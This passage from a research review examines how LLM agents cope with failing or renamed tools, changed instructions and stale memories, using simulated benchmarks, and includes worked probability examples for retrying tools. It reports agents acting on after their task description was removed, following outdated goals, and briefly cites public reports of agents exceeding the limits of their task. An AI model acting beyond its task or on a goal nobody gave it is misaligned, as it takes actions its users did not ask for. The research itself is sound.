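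After a timeout, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the call immediately 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 47% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13%. Timeouts did not count towards the limit on actions, so retrying was usually the best response. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 85% of its episodes despite its low retry rate.

Toh and colleagues argue that most models retried less in the combined condition because they could no longer tell noise from a lasting change. Their figures only weakly support this. The share of timed-out calls that a model eventually repeated fell for eight of the 15 models and rose for the other seven. For Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 79% to 89%. That model's calls to moved names also rose, from 2.3 to 5.3 per task, which would fit an agent that treats lasting changes as noise. But the combined condition also included the step limits, so the cause is uncertain. A moved name also gives a different response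 from a timeout, so an attentive agent could distinguish them after one call.

After an agent detects a change, it has to work out how much of its knowledge still holds. Each change leaves 21 of the 28 tool names as they were and rotates the other seven in a cycle. Suppose X used to run a search, Y read files and Z listed folders. The agent calls X to search, but gets a list of folders. Since Z used to list folders, it calls Z and finds that Z now reads files. Y used to read files, so it calls Y, which now runs the search. With seven names in the cycle, this method takes at most six extra calls if the agent already knew every tool. The expected number is about 4.25 per task, because some tasks don't need any of the tools that moved.

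The models did not use this method reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro called the next name in the chain within three actions 11% of the time, the same as choosing at random among the names it knew. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 14% of the time, against 11% for random choice, and more reasoning didn't consistently raise the figure. Toh and colleagues estimate that recovery took Gemini 5.6 times and Claude 7.5 times as many extra actions as the ideal method. Part of that excess came from learning tools for the first time, which the models also had to do when no names moved. Compared with the condition without changes, the moves added about 19 actions per task for Gemini and 21 for Claude, still more than four times the ideal. However, real software updates seldom pass names around in a cycle.

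### When the instructions or the surroundings change

The user's goal can also change, and here too an agent may carry on as before. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through a session but kept the record of earlier actions. The prompt allowed the agent to ask what to do. GPT-5.6-Sol still took an action in 81% of its responses in a simulated household, 37% in a science game and 95% in an online shop.

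When a model has no stated goal, the earlier actions may suggest what the user wanted, so this case differs somewhat from following an outdated goal. A second experiment tests the use of outdated goals more directly. The researchers fine-tuned smaller open models on recorded sessions, then gave them a new task for which the next recorded action was wrong. As training went on, the models generally took that action more often. In one case, a model correctly restated that it should put two cellphones in the safe, then put the one it was holding in a drawer.

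The new goal was visible in these prompts, so the models did not need to infer a hidden change. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on the recorded sessions is the cause. In those sessions, the earlier actions always agree with the goal, so a model can often predict the next action from the earlier ones without checking the goal. The researchers' remedy penalises a model if fine-tuning makes its predictions less sensitive to a change of task. For one 8-billion-parameter model, it raised average success in unfamiliar settings from 42.5% to 47.6%.

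*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines several kinds of change in one game. The agent explores a grid to collect three keys and reach a door. It sees only nearby squares, sometimes incorrectly, and its moves sometimes fail by chance. Every 25 steps, the reliability and energy use of the agent's actions can change, and every 50 steps the game moves the agent to another square. Four frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, won between 22% and 50% of games, depending on the model and the size of the grid.

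These win rates are weak evidence of whether the agents could detect change. The agents could read about the environmental shifts in the game's log, and the main test had no version with the same noise but no shifts. The agent's own abilities also began a lasting drift after 100 steps, but the four models' winning games averaged between 23 and 85 steps, so they usually ended before the drift began. Separate tests varied one difficulty at a time, with only five games per setting.

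All the evidence on failing tools and changing surroundings comes from simulations. It shows errors that agents can make, but not how often deployed agents mistake an outage for a lasting change, or the reverse. The simulated faults are also simpler than real ones. ToolMaze's transient faults always clear after one call, and ScrambleToolBench draws each timeout independently, whereas failures in a real outage tend to cluster. Liu and colleagues cite public reports of agents exceeding the limits of their task, but those reports are not about changes in tools.

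### Memories that go stale and become useful again

An agent that keeps notes between tasks can carry an old belief into a new situation. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey research on agents that learn in context from rewards and outcomes. They argue that the central problem in a changing environment is to work out which parts of the context are still valid. They define the value of a stored item c as

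E[future reward with c in the context − future reward without c].

An item has a positive value if it helps the agent's present decisions and a negative value if it misleads the agent, regardless of the item's age. In Ye's scheduling test, a note to use group A would help during the first 15 turns, do harm while only group B worked, and help again in the branch where A returned. An agent that had deleted the note would have to rediscover that group A worked.

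In memory experiments by Toh and colleagues, the benefit of remembering more outweighed the harm from stale entries. They gave four models a store for recording what each tool did and how to solve each kind of task, which the models could update as they worked. When tool names moved between tasks, the store raised the average share of completed episodes by 14 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share rose from 35% to 60%, although its calls to outdated names also rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.8 per task.

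In one episode, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected that names had moved and cleared its notes on the tools, keeping only its progress on the task. Marking the notes as unconfirmed would have been better than deleting them. Three quarters of the names had not moved, so most of the notes were probably still correct if they had been up to date before the change. Toh and colleagues, however, present the deletion as careful memory management.

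### Dates, detectors and deliberate tests

Adding a date to each note helps an agent judge whether it still applies. Suppose a working tool has a 0.5% chance of breaking each hour, and a broken one has a 10% chance of recovering each hour. A note that the tool is broken is about 90% likely to be true after one hour, 36% after ten hours and 11% after a day. A note that the tool works stays reliable much longer, since the chance that it has become false never rises above about 5%. A single expiry time for all notes would therefore keep fault reports too long or discard notes about working tools too early.

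Run and Ding list several established methods for handling change, including change-point detection, sliding windows, discounting and restarts. Windows and discounting gradually lose evidence about a regime that may return, whereas a change detector allows an agent to keep it. For an agent's tools, the detector could be a small program outside the model that records successes and failures and calculates the probability of a break, as in the example with three failures. It would need a realistic estimate of how often each tool fails by chance, and it would have to check the content of answers, because counting error codes misses silent faults.

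A detector can't learn that an abandoned tool has recovered unless the agent tries it again. Suppose the agent's usual tool works 90% of the time when it is healthy, but broke some time ago, and the agent now uses a substitute that works 70% of the time. If p is the probability that the usual tool has recovered and N is the number of calls left after the test, one test changes the expected number of successes by

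p × (0.9 + 0.18N) − 0.7.

This assumes that the agent returns to the usual tool only if the test succeeds, and that neither tool changes again. With 100 calls left, a test is worthwhile if the chance of recovery is above about 4%; with five left, the threshold is about 39%. If the agent can repeat a failed request with the substitute, a failed test only delays the answer, so testing is worthwhile at an even lower chance of recovery. Tests should use harmless requests where possible, such as looking up a free time slot, because repeating a payment or an email can do damage even when the tool works.
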